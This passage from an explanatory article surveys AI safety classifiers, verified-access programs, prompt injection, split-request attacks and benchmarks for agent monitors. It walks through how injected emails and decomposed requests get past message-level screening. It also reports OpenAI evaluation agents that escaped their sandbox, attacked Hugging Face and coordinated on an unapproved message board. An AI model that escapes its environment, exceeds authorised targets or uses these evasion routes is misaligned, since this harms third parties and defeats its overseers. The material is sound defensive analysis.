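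If that account is right, the extra false positives gave very little protection from hackers. But every user had lost nearly three weeks of access because of the bypass. A company whose product can become unavailable because of a minor jailbreak has a reason to accept more false positives than the danger would justify, and its users may agree.

### What has changed since the launch

At launch, Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company expected fallbacks on benign requests to decline over time. The largest reported improvement came on 7 August, when an updated biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic had revised the classifier's constitution to spell out more benign uses, with comments from internal and external experts, and then retrained the classifier. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology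 should now mostly get through. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, which now goes to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

The 85% figure compares the number of fallbacks before and after the change. It doesn't measure how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes, so it doesn't give a false positive rate either. It also doesn't measure how much harmful content the new classifier misses. Anthropic says only that it checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications.

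Opus 5, released in July, has lighter restrictions. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, its biology questions never trigger a fallback, because Anthropic considers the model less dangerous in that field, and its cyber fallbacks are rarer than Fable 5's. Opus 5 allows scanning source code for vulnerabilities but not writing exploits. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and the user's stored memory, and any of these can trigger a fallback. Someone who asks an innocent question about a long document may not know which part triggered it.

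Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, with what Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) called adjusted safety interventions. Anthropic reports that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. It says it chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

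Those statements are compatible only because Anthropic defines a false positive here as a use "the classifier is not intended to block". A harmless request inside the safety margin doesn't count, since the classifier is meant to block it. But the June post on redeploying Fable 5 called such blocks false positives. Under the September definition, a company could widen the margin, block more harmless requests and still truthfully report fewer false positives. Users would learn more from the share of harmless requests that fall back for any reason, broken down by subject.

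### Do the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers?

Anthropic argues for accepting so many false positives first because of the harm a missed request could do. The same question about a vulnerability can come from someone who wants to fix it or someone who wants to exploit it, and a model that finds vulnerabilities better than almost any human expert would help both. Attackers can make money from exploiting vulnerabilities, so they will keep looking for gaps in the safeguards. Anthropic also argues that the realistic alternative was to delay the public release. For biology, it says, waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the great majority who never ask about pathogens.

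Critics object that the restrictions hinder defenders, while attackers can avoid them. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own project. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it from making the change. He eventually used GLM 5.3, a model with freely downloadable weights, to confirm the flaw and help fix it. He points out that criminals can use such models without anyone's approval. Veracode's *Why Restricting AI Code Security Tools Is the Wrong Answer* adds that security teams pay a premium for Fable 5, which then downgrades itself on the questions they most need answered. Veracode sells software security tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but Fable 5 did cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models.

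Both sides have a point, but mostly about different requests. When unguarded models can already do a task, such as finding an ordinary flaw in a small program, blocking Fable 5 takes nothing away from attackers and only inconveniences everyone else. Anthropic's own tests after the Amazon report support the objection for these tasks, since so many weaker models could do the same work. When only the strongest models can do a task, attackers have no unguarded substitute, so the block does deprive them of a capability. It also deprives defenders of that capability when they could have used it to find their flaws before attackers did.

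The engineer's story also shows a limit to the objection. The false positive wasted his time and tried his patience, but it didn't leave his product insecure, because the other model could fix the security problem. False positives do more harm to people who don't know that alternatives exist or whose employers don't allow them.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and the first criterion is how far the jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools. It would make sense to judge blocks the same way. A safety margin around a task may well be worth its false positives if no other available model can do the task, but probably isn't if a free model does it just as well. The answer will change as free models improve, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison regularly.

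### Checking who is asking

A better classifier can't fully solve this, because the decisive facts often aren't in the text. "Write a working exploit for this server" reads the same whether or not the server's owner has hired the person who typed it. Verified access supplies some of these facts by checking the user's identity and work in advance.

Verification helps because fewer verified users intend harm. Suppose that 5% of strangers who ask for a working exploit plan to attack somebody, compared with 0.05% of verified testers (invented numbers). If the service blocks requests with more than a 1% probability of harm, it should block the stranger's request and allow the tester's, even though the wording is identical.

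Anthropic's scheme began with a single level of access to certain Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it has had three, which also cover Mythos models:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | organisations and individuals | two days |
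| Red Team Access | authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | organisations, for up to 75 users | two weeks, with delays because of demand |
| Specialized Access | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | organisations, for up to 25 users | none |

Some requests remain off limits in every tier, such as those for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or anything with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work even after approval.

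Individual applicants need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must supply their registration details and confirm that they follow certain security practices, such as replacing access keys at least every seven days. These rules matter because anyone who steals an approved account gets the trust given to its owner. A small testing firm that has no accreditation, recent credit for finding a vulnerability or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Work for clients needs separate approval.

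Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A false positive in its monitoring could therefore leave a security firm without its main tool in the middle of a job.

OpenAI has a largely similar programme. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described three levels in June 2026: standard safeguards, more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for work such as authorised penetration testing. OpenAI allows only internal use and doesn't guarantee approval. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals go through a government ID check, and since 1 September they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey. Those who don't can still use ChatGPT with standard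 access.

OpenAI also lets members contest a block by sending its support team the exact message, the time, the model and a short description of the task, with sensitive details removed. This gives OpenAI a record of specific errors, which is more useful than a general complaint that the model refuses too much.

Neither company claims that verification stops all misuse, and OpenAI acknowledges in its application form for organisations that it does not. A passport identifies a user but doesn't show whether the owner of a particular server has agreed to a test, and a tester at an honest company may still misuse the access. The providers therefore keep monitoring approved users and want to keep the data for that purpose.

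This is a serious problem for security work. A conversation about an unrepaired flaw would be useful to an attacker, and a testing firm's contract may forbid storing it with anyone else. The engineer complained in the techtipsy post that joining Anthropic's program meant giving up any exemption from data retention. That is broadly true, but the program makes an exception for organisations already exempt for Fable or Mythos models. Retention isn't limited to verified users either. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all business traffic on models of that class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find and reduce false positives.

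Anthropic and OpenAI are both working on ways to monitor misuse without holding customers' data themselves. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure controlled by the customer. Anthropic was still rolling it out in phases in autumn 2026. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI has previewed a method that looks for risky activity but discards prompts and responses after each request. If these systems work as described, they would prevent much of the loss of privacy for large customers.

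They wouldn't help people who have no reason to apply. Anthropic says its Cyber Verification Program isn't needed for everyday secure development, including reviewing code and patching known issues. The engineer's one-line fix seems to fit that description, but the classifier blocked it. A pupil asking what protein is or a patient trying to understand an oncologist's letter wouldn't send in a passport first either. Only a classifier with fewer false positives would help these people.

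## Why screening messages misses attacks carried out through agents

Even a more precise classifier would miss many attacks carried out through agents, because the text of a message often doesn't contain the evidence. The complaint that classifiers judge "text alone" covers three different problems. The harm may be spread over many messages, none of which is harmful by itself. The harmful instruction may arrive in an email or web page that the agent reads, and look like ordinary office text. Or the harm may depend on facts outside the text, such as who owns a server or what the user has allowed the agent to do.

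These problems need different remedies. A classifier that reads the whole conversation may recognise a harmful task from its parts, but the conversation may not show who owns the server.

### Harm in pieces

Suppose somebody asks when the neighbours go on holiday, whether they have a dog, and how to open a jammed window. Each question is harmless, but together they could be preparation for a burglary. A split request, which the research literature calls a decomposition attack, divides a harmful task into parts that each look benign.

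Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, a paper from the University of Oxford, describe the problem with two probabilities:

P(h | m_t) ≈ 0, but P(h | m₁, …, m_t) → 1

where h is the harmful goal, m_t is the latest message, and m₁ to m_t are all the messages so far. Someone who reads only the latest message has almost no reason to suspect the goal, while someone who reads everything can be nearly certain of it.

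Lowering the threshold doesn't help catch a split request if its parts look like ordinary messages. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of benign messages and flags the parts of a split request at the same rate. It then has a 1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8% chance of flagging at least one part of a seven-part request. But it also flags something in 6.8% of harmless seven-message conversations, so a flag is no evidence of an attack. The parts of a real attack probably look slightly more suspicious than the average message, in which case the classifier would do slightly better than chance.

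Reading the whole conversation helps only if all the parts are in it.

### An email about a restructuring

Prompt injection can defeat a classifier with a single message. OpenAI reproduces an email that outside security researchers used in a 2025 attack on ChatGPT. It reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Most of its requests are ordinary chores, such as finishing job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance department. But it also asks the recipient's AI assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a URL, and claims the assistant is authorised to do so. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about their new employee process.

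The email is harmful because it falsely claims authorisation, but it contains no threat, slur or mention of a weapon, and a real personnel department could send a very similar email about a system it really uses. Some companies put a filter between the agent and the outside world to separate malicious from ordinary text. OpenAI says such filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind, because the filter has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

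Private data is a common target of prompt injection, and OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* lists extracting it among the possible goals. An address is harmless text wherever it appears, so a classifier that checks the outgoing message won't flag it.

### One command in two folders

Programmers often use the command `rm -rf data`, which deletes a folder called "data" and everything in it without asking for confirmation. This is routine when the folder holds temporary files that a script can recreate in a minute, but the same command could destroy years of work if the folder holds the only copy of a laboratory's measurements.

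The user's permission matters too. One user may have told the agent to delete that folder, while another may only have asked it to free some disk space. A classifier that can read the earlier messages can tell these cases apart, and it may also find a list of the folder's contents in an earlier tool result. But the conversation may not show whether a backup exists or whether a colleague still needs the files.

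Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, objects that Llama Guard's verdict on a command to delete an entire file system would depend on the surrounding text rather than on the deletion being irreversible. That case is easier than the data folder case. A simple rule could block the command, because hardly anyone wants an agent to delete everything, but a rule against deleting folders called "data" would stop a great deal of legitimate work.

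These cases don't require an attacker. Yang cites earlier research indicating that the most common incidents are accidents, in which an agent turns a harmless instruction into a destructive series of steps. A moderation classifier then has no malicious text to find. Running the agent in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) limits the damage but doesn't supply the missing facts. Yang points out that an agent that sends out a customer database over a permitted connection is still within its sandbox.

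### What OpenAI's endpoint sees

Developers who request moderation results along with a generated response get only partial coverage of an agent's tool calls. OpenAI says the check covers the arguments of a tool call and the tool's output when they appear in the conversation. It doesn't cover the tool's name, its description or its schema, which is the formal list of inputs the tool accepts. Here is what that means for an invented tool that deletes customer accounts:

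| Part of the tool call | Example | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | delete_account | no |
| Description | "Permanently removes an account" | no |
| Schema | one field, for a customer number | no |
| Arguments | customer: 4471 | yes, if in the conversation |
| Output | "Done" | yes, if in the conversation |

The same arguments and output could come from a tool that only updates the customer's newsletter settings. A developer can give the classifier more context by writing out the whole call, including the tool's name, and sending it to the standalone endpoint as text, but the classifier still wouldn't have a suitable category.

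None of the thirteen categories covers an action that the user didn't authorise. Eleven concern harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content or violence. The other two, illicit and illicit/violent, come closest, but OpenAI defines them as advice or instructions on how to commit illicit acts. An agent that deletes an account isn't giving advice or instructions, so even a classifier that applied all thirteen definitions perfectly would let the deletion through, whether or not the customer had agreed to it.

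The endpoint can still catch some harmful actions from their wording. If an agent sends someone a death threat, the tool call's arguments contain the text of the threat, and the category for threatening harassment applies.

Other classifiers have the same gap. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) introduces a guardrail for agents and compares it with ten others. The comparison could cover only safe-or-unsafe verdicts, because the other guardrails had no categories that matched the paper's list of agent risks.

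Tests of a model's text are also a poor guide to its actions. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), GPT-5.3 did better than GPT-5.2 on a content evaluation (9.4% against 17.0%, where lower is better), but made unsafe tool calls about twice as often (16.8% against 8.0%). The paper attributes this to OpenAI optimising GPT-5.3 for coding as an agent, which probably made it more willing to use tools of any kind. Adding a text-only check didn't always help. For agents that handled financial transactions, it raised the rate of unsafe tool calls from 4.5% to 6.5%, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

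### When a run becomes harmful

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark to test split requests and prompt injections together. It contains about 6,200 trajectories. Each trajectory is a full record of one agent run, including its messages, tool calls and tool results. A second system, called a monitor, reads each trajectory step by step and scores how suspicious it is.

Most earlier benchmarks ask whether a monitor flags a harmful run at all. This one also asks when, because a flag can come too late to be of any use. If an agent has already sent a stolen file, nobody can call it back. The researchers define three points in a harmful run:

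- E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful.
- O is the first message in which it commits to the attacker's overall goal.
- O_exec is the first tool call at or after O, which carries the goal out.

The harm window is the stretch from E to O_exec:

W = [E, O_exec], with E ≤ O ≤ O_exec.

One example has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71. At message 14 the agent drafts a phishing email to trick employees into giving up their passwords, and at message 25 it commits to sending the email. At message 67 it announces that it will send stolen financial data to the attacker, and at message 68 it does. The harm window therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 14 is early, since an unsent draft hasn't harmed anyone, and a flag at message 71 is late.

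This window is unusually long for split requests, with a median of 10 messages. The median is only 2 for injections, where the agent typically says what it will do and then does it.

The benchmark contains these trajectories:

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Split requests that the agent carries out | 582 |
| The same, mixed with unrelated harmless requests | 582 |
| Harmless tasks with several steps | 583 |
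| Split requests that the agent eventually refuses | 1,644 |
| Injections that the agent obeys | 1,881 |
| Injections that the agent ignores | 947 |

The split requests come from an existing dataset and have three to thirteen parts each. The injections come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with email, banking, travel and Slack.

### Judging the action

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups. Fourteen prompted a general-purpose language model, and three used guard models (Llama Guard 4 with two different lists of categories, and Qwen3Guard). The table shows four of the prompts, all run on Google's Gemma 4. Recall and the share of first flags inside the harm window are each the highest value reached with a false positive rate of at most 10%, so the two can come from different thresholds.

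| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split: AUC | Split: recall | Split: in window | Injection: AUC | Injection: recall | Injection: in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one agent message | the agent's action | 0.90 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.92 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| the whole conversation | the intent behind the tasks | 0.96 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.52 | none | none |
| the whole conversation | the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
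| quotes another model selects | how suspicious the agent is | 0.95 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The second and third monitors can read the same conversation, but one judges whether the tasks as a whole suggest malicious intent, while the other judges what the agent is doing now. On split requests, their AUC and recall are almost the same, but the action monitor puts far more of its first flags inside the harm window (43.3% against 16.6%). On injections, the intent monitor's AUC drops to 0.52, barely better than guessing. It has no recall figure there because it gave its highest score to 63% of the benign trajectories, so no threshold could keep its false positives under 10%.

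Every injection trajectory in the benchmark contains the malicious instruction, including the benign ones, where the agent reads it and continues with the user's task. A monitor that judges the conversation therefore receives the same hostile text whether or not the agent obeyed, while a monitor that judges the action only has to detect whether the agent followed the instruction.

Despite the 0.52, the monitor may therefore have detected all the injections, including those that did no damage. A security team that wants to know about every attempted attack would find some of those "false positives" useful. But if a service stopped the agent at every flag, anyone who could get an email into the user's inbox could halt the agent's work.

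Some other monitors that judged content did worse than this explanation suggests. The few that could stay within the 10% limit caught 16% to 25% of the injections that agents obeyed, and most of their flags came before the malicious text arrived.

Judging actions also worked better with models other than Gemma. On injections, monitors that judged the latest action had an AUC between 0.81 and 0.99 across ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, while monitors that read the whole conversation and judged its intent had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.71 across nine models. The action monitor did worst with small models. It caught 46.3% of the injections the agent obeyed when it used a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, compared with 99.8% when it used the 27-billion-parameter version.

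Rereading the conversation also takes more compute as a run gets longer. If a monitor rereads everything after each of 30 equally long messages, it processes 30 × 31 / 2 = 465 messages' worth of text, compared with 30 if it reads each message once.

### The guard models

Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.91 on split requests and caught 83.4% of them at the same 10% limit. The Gemma monitor that read one message at a time caught slightly fewer (80.7%) on the same trajectories. So a moderation classifier can recognise a split request when it receives the whole conversation. On injections, Llama Guard 4's AUC fell to 0.80 and its recall to 49.1%, while Qwen3Guard's recall fell from 69.3% to 24.2%.

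Neither guard has a category for prompt injection, so these results partly measure what the guards' makers designed them to detect. Replacing Llama Guard's categories with the benchmark's policy list left its AUC on injections unchanged. The experiments also predate some guards designed for agents, which might do better.

*ToolSafe* (2026) found much the same pattern. Most guard models it tested detected unsafe tool calls well when they followed from a malicious user's request, but considerably worse when an injection caused them. Many also flagged harmless tool calls after an injection had appeared in the conversation. Such a guard can raise false alarms for the rest of a run, even if the agent has ignored the injection.

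### Early flags and refusals

All the monitors were poor at timing their flags on split requests. Even the best monitor placed its first flag inside the harm window in only about half of the harmful trajectories. The published shares are also somewhat too high, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same trajectories they used for testing. With thresholds fixed in advance, Gemma's shares fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

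Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. None of the main monitors flagged more than 3% of the harmful trajectories late. For someone who only wants to prevent harm, early flags are better than late ones. The monitor that judged intent was often early by only one message, because it flagged the user's request before the agent acted on it. Counting only its scores for the agent's own messages raised its share of well-timed flags from 17% to 41%.

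Early flags still have a drawback, because a reviewer may find nothing harmful yet. In the researchers' sample of 21 early flags, many were on preparatory steps that didn't directly cause harm, and in one case nothing up to that point was harmful. A reviewer who sees many flags like these may start dismissing them.

False positives are easier to see when the agent refuses. For each of 548 split requests, the researchers made three copies that end with the agent refusing to go on. In the copies where it refuses at the first harmful step, the agent never does anything harmful. Monitors that judged intent still flagged between 82% and 99% of these copies on nine of the ten models, and typically rated the refusal 8 or 9 out of 10 for suspicion. Monitors that judged the action flagged between 28% and 48% on most models. OpenAI's endpoint also wrongly flagged refusals about bombs and weapons.

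A false positive rate of 10% would also be far too high for most services. If 0.1% of a service's runs were harmful, fewer than one in a hundred of the action monitor's flags would be correct. Gemma's scores were too coarse for a much stricter limit. At a 2% false positive rate, five of the six pairings of its three main monitors with the two attack types had no usable threshold.

### How realistic are the trajectories?

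Pramod and colleagues had a language model, Gemma 4, complete all the trajectories, including the tool results, and no real tool ever ran. This kept the tests safe but probably made the harmful runs easier to recognise.

The researchers showed Gemma the attacker's goal so that it would understand what each part of a split request was for. Gemma sometimes acted on the goal before the user had asked for the final step. A real agent that doesn't know the goal would probably write messages that look more innocent. This may help explain why a monitor that read one message at a time still caught 78.4% of the split requests, even though their parts are supposed to look benign.

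In cases where the agent obeyed an injection, an automatic check required it to name the injected target, such as a recipient or an account, or to state that it was following the embedded instruction. Real agents don't always say what they are about to do, so recall is likely to be lower in practice than the reported 99.7%.

The labels are uncertain too. Claude Opus 5 was used to mark where the harm began in each split request, but it found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 trajectories. When GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 of the trajectories, it chose the same message in 27. Most of the differences were over whether an action was harmful at all, which human annotators also find hard to judge in borderline posts.

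The benchmark also contains no attackers who adapt to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues say that a good result suggests a monitor will catch unintentional policy breaches, but does not show how well it would withstand a deliberate adversary. The comparison between judging content and judging actions is more convincing than the scores, because its result held for every model tested both ways and has a clear explanation.

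### A spying campaign made of routine tasks

Real attackers have exploited some of the same weaknesses. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

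According to Anthropic, the campaign's individual technical tasks looked legitimate on their own. The operators also falsely claimed to work for real security companies that were testing their clients' defences. As with any request for an exploit, the wording of a task can't show whether the target has agreed to it.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its busiest, the attack made thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person. A classifier that scores one message at a time can't measure how many others were sent with it.

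The case doesn't show how often message screening fails, because Anthropic doesn't report how many messages its classifiers flagged. Anthropic responded partly by improving its cyber classifiers, so it evidently thinks they can catch more of this kind of activity. Anthropic is also the only source for most of the details.

### A break-in that no user requested

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out and looked for ways to pass the test, including on other companies' systems. OpenAI describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

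The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) describes an investigation by the research institute METR, which found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it ran the evaluation without the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The breach therefore isn't evidence that those classifiers failed.

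Screening the original prompts would have been of little use. They contained instructions to attack software, so a cyber classifier might well have flagged them all, even though OpenAI had authorised those attacks. The attacks on Hugging Face were unauthorised because of their target, which a classifier can't detect without information about which targets are allowed.

In reasoning that OpenAI published, one of the agents noted that it was attacking a third party and wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." A monitor that read such reasoning might have flagged the attack, and OpenAI is now putting much more computing power into this kind of monitoring. However, OpenAI improved its monitor with hindsight before using it to review the incident, so the review can't show what the monitor would have caught in July.

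The alarm that led OpenAI to the agents came from its security monitoring, which picked up unusual use of credentials on 19 July. Investigators connected this to the breach a day later. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed one of the agents' routes, removed exposed credentials and resumed its cyber evaluations. The people leading that response didn't yet understand the message board's significance, although another team had seen an agent using it in late May.

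## Checking sessions and actions as well as text

OpenAI's early warnings came weeks apart and reached different teams, so nobody connected them in time. A guardrail that checks each message alone can similarly miss a pattern spread across several messages. Developers can add checks that cover a whole session or evaluate each tool call before it runs, and they can limit what an agent is able to do.

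### Scoring a whole conversation

Session scoring gives a conversation a running risk score that changes with each message. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, built such a score from three signals:

- Drift measures how far the topic has moved from the user's opening request.
- Disclosure measures how much the model has revealed about each person, organisation or place, with more weight on sensitive details.
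- Compliance measures whether the model has become less likely to refuse.

To calculate drift, software turns the opening request and the conversation at turn t into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, e₀ and e_t, and compares them:

drift(t) = 1 − (e₀ · e_t) / (‖e₀‖ ‖e_t‖)

The simplest version of the score scales each signal to between 0 and 1 and adds them up with fixed weights:

risk(t) = 0.35 · drift(t) + 0.45 · disclosure(t) + 0.20 · compliance(t)

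The weighted sum worked badly on 1,200 conversations that Mishra and colleagues generated, half of them harmful, with eight user messages each. Its AUC was 0.598, and a threshold meant to catch 90% of the harmful conversations also flagged two thirds of the harmless ones. Mentions of famous people caused part of the problem. In one type of harmful conversation, the user gradually collects facts about a private person, while the harmless counterparts are about figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. The name-detection software found more names in the harmless conversations, so the AUC for this type was 0.159, far worse than guessing.

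A small neural network that learned to combine the signals did much better, with an AUC of 0.993. This fell to 0.829 when a language model reworded the templates behind the conversations, so the network had partly learned the wording. A second version, trained to ignore the type of attack, scored 0.919 with both wordings. But it still failed on some types of attack missing from its training data. After training on four other types, it had an AUC of 0.259 on split requests.

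Mishra and colleagues also tested the scorers on 750 gradual attacks, which they describe as human-written, and 222 harmless chats from real users. Each conversation has three user messages.

| Scorer | AUC | False positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.063 | 98.7% |
| Neural network | 0.919 | 16.2% |
| Neural network, second version | 0.929 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 0.695 | 100% |
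| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.997 | 100% |

Both guard models read the full transcript, so the amount of text can't explain the large gap between them. The Oxford benchmark is better evidence that more text helps, because its Gemma monitors caught more split requests when they could read the whole conversation.

The two figures for Qwen3Guard also contradict each other, because a classifier that can't reach 90% recall without flagging everything can't have an AUC above 0.95. The attacks and the harmless chats come from different datasets, so a high AUC may partly come from telling the datasets apart, as with Fomin's probes and the Enron emails.

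The thresholds don't carry over well either. At the threshold chosen on synthetic conversations, the first network caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. The second version, retrained on five types of attack, flagged every harmless chat in another sample at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492. Mishra and colleagues sensibly recommend setting the threshold on harmless chats. But when such a small change in the threshold takes the false positive rate from 100% to zero, a slight shift in the traffic could return it to 100%.

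### When length gives the answer away

Tests of session scoring, unlike tests on single messages, can be skewed by the number of messages in each conversation. Mishra and colleagues examined an older collection of 1,800 conversations based on the CoSafe dataset. All 750 gradual attacks in it have three user messages, and all 1,050 of the other conversations have one, so a classifier that only counts user messages gets an AUC of 1.0.

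The weighted sum had an AUC of 0.9999 on this collection. When the researchers compared the same attacks with 132 harmless chats of equal length, the AUC dropped to 0.083, meaning the harmless chat nearly always got the higher score. Ordinary users wander from topic to topic, which raises the drift signal and makes their chats look more dangerous. The threshold from the original collection flagged all 120 harmless chats in one sample.

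Many of the 1,050 short conversations are direct attacks in a single message, so a scorer could get perfect results on this collection by treating blunt requests for harmful material as safe.

A tester can avoid this problem by pairing each harmful conversation with a harmless one of the same length and on the same topic, as Mishra and colleagues did with their synthetic set. Reporting the AUC of the message count alone also helps. With agents, the number of tool calls could similarly reveal which sessions are harmful.

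### Checking a tool call before it runs

An action check judges a proposed tool call in context. To test such checks, *ToolSafe* introduced TS-Bench, a benchmark of single steps. Each example contains the available tools, the user's request, everything the agent has done so far and its proposed next call. The label (safe, controversial or unsafe) applies only to that call. If the agent has read a prompt injection but its next call does what the user asked, the call is labeled safe.

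The steps come from language models' runs on existing tests for agents. One part uses AgentDojo, where the danger comes from prompt injections, and has 868 safe and 352 unsafe steps. Another uses AgentHarm, where users themselves ask for harmful things.

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) used both parts to test a 4-billion-parameter guard that reads the same information. The F1 scores below are theirs. The other columns are estimates from the published accuracy and F1, assuming the AgentHarm part consisted of *ToolSafe*'s 210 unsafe and 206 safe steps, without the controversial ones.

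| Guard | Injected actions: F1 | Unsafe steps caught | Safe steps flagged | Harmful requests: F1 | Unsafe steps caught | Safe steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 77.3 | 67% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.1 | 17% | 4% | 82.3 | 82% | 18% |
| StepGuard | 93.0 | 99% | 6% | 75.2 | 79% | 31% |

Qwen3Guard flagged almost nothing in the injection part, but its accuracy was still 71.1% because 71.1% of the steps are safe. An injected action is typically an ordinary one, such as a bank transfer or an email, with nothing harmful in its wording. *ToolSafe* found the opposite problem with GPT-4o, which caught every unsafe step in this part but, judging by its accuracy, also flagged about 62% of the safe ones.

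On harmful requests, the two content classifiers did better than StepGuard, mainly because they flagged fewer safe steps. For now, this is a good reason to use both kinds of guard. But StepGuard's weakness probably comes from its training data. Only 2.2% of Zheng and colleagues' generated examples involved a malicious instruction or jailbreak, compared with 62.9% for indirect prompt injection. When they added 1,000 examples of harmful requests to the training data, StepGuard's F1 on such requests rose by 7.8 points, to about the level of Llama Guard 3, and its F1 on injected actions fell by only 0.2 points. A single well-trained guard might be enough.

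### Runs that differ at one step

A guard can learn to flag any run that contains an injection, or any call to a powerful tool such as one that transfers money. To discourage both shortcuts, Zheng and colleagues generated their training runs in groups. Suppose an agent has to pay an invoice and finds a note in the supplier's email that tells it to use a different bank account. A group would then contain four runs:

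| Run | What the agent does | Label of the critical step |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | pays the account in the note | unsafe |
| Refuse | reads the same note and declines to pay | safe |
| Aware | reads the same note, points out the risk and pays the account on file | safe |
| Benign | uses the same payment tool in a task with no attack | safe |

The first three runs are identical up to the critical step, so the guard can't infer the right label from the note or anything else in the earlier history. The fourth run trains the guard not to treat the payment tool as dangerous in itself. Adding benign runs of this kind raised the F1 on harmful requests from 69.2 to 75.2 in the first stage of training.

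After that stage, the guard judged 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones, so it blocked too much. The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The guard gives several answers to each example, and each answer earns half a point for the right verdict and another half for also naming the right source of risk. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely:

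A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is an answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Zheng and colleagues multiply A by a weight that depends on which kind of example the guard currently gets wrong more often. In simplified form, if d is its accuracy on unsafe examples minus its accuracy on safe ones, the weights are

safe examples: 1 + λ · max(d, 0)
unsafe examples: 1 + λ · max(−d, 0)

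where λ controls the strength of the correction. With λ = 2 and d = 0.2, for instance, safe examples count 1.4 times as much as unsafe ones. As the gap closes, the weights return to 1. A further factor corrects for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the reweighting raised the guard's accuracy on safe examples from 75.3% to 78.4% and lowered it on unsafe ones from 88.3% to 86.4%. The shift was modest, and the guard still misjudged more than a fifth of the safe examples. The effect on working agents was larger. They completed 90.7% of tasks in AgentDojo, up from 85.3%, and 66.7% in AgentDyn, another test with injections, up from 60.0%. Attacks succeeded only 0.3 percentage points more often in each.

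### Guarding a running agent

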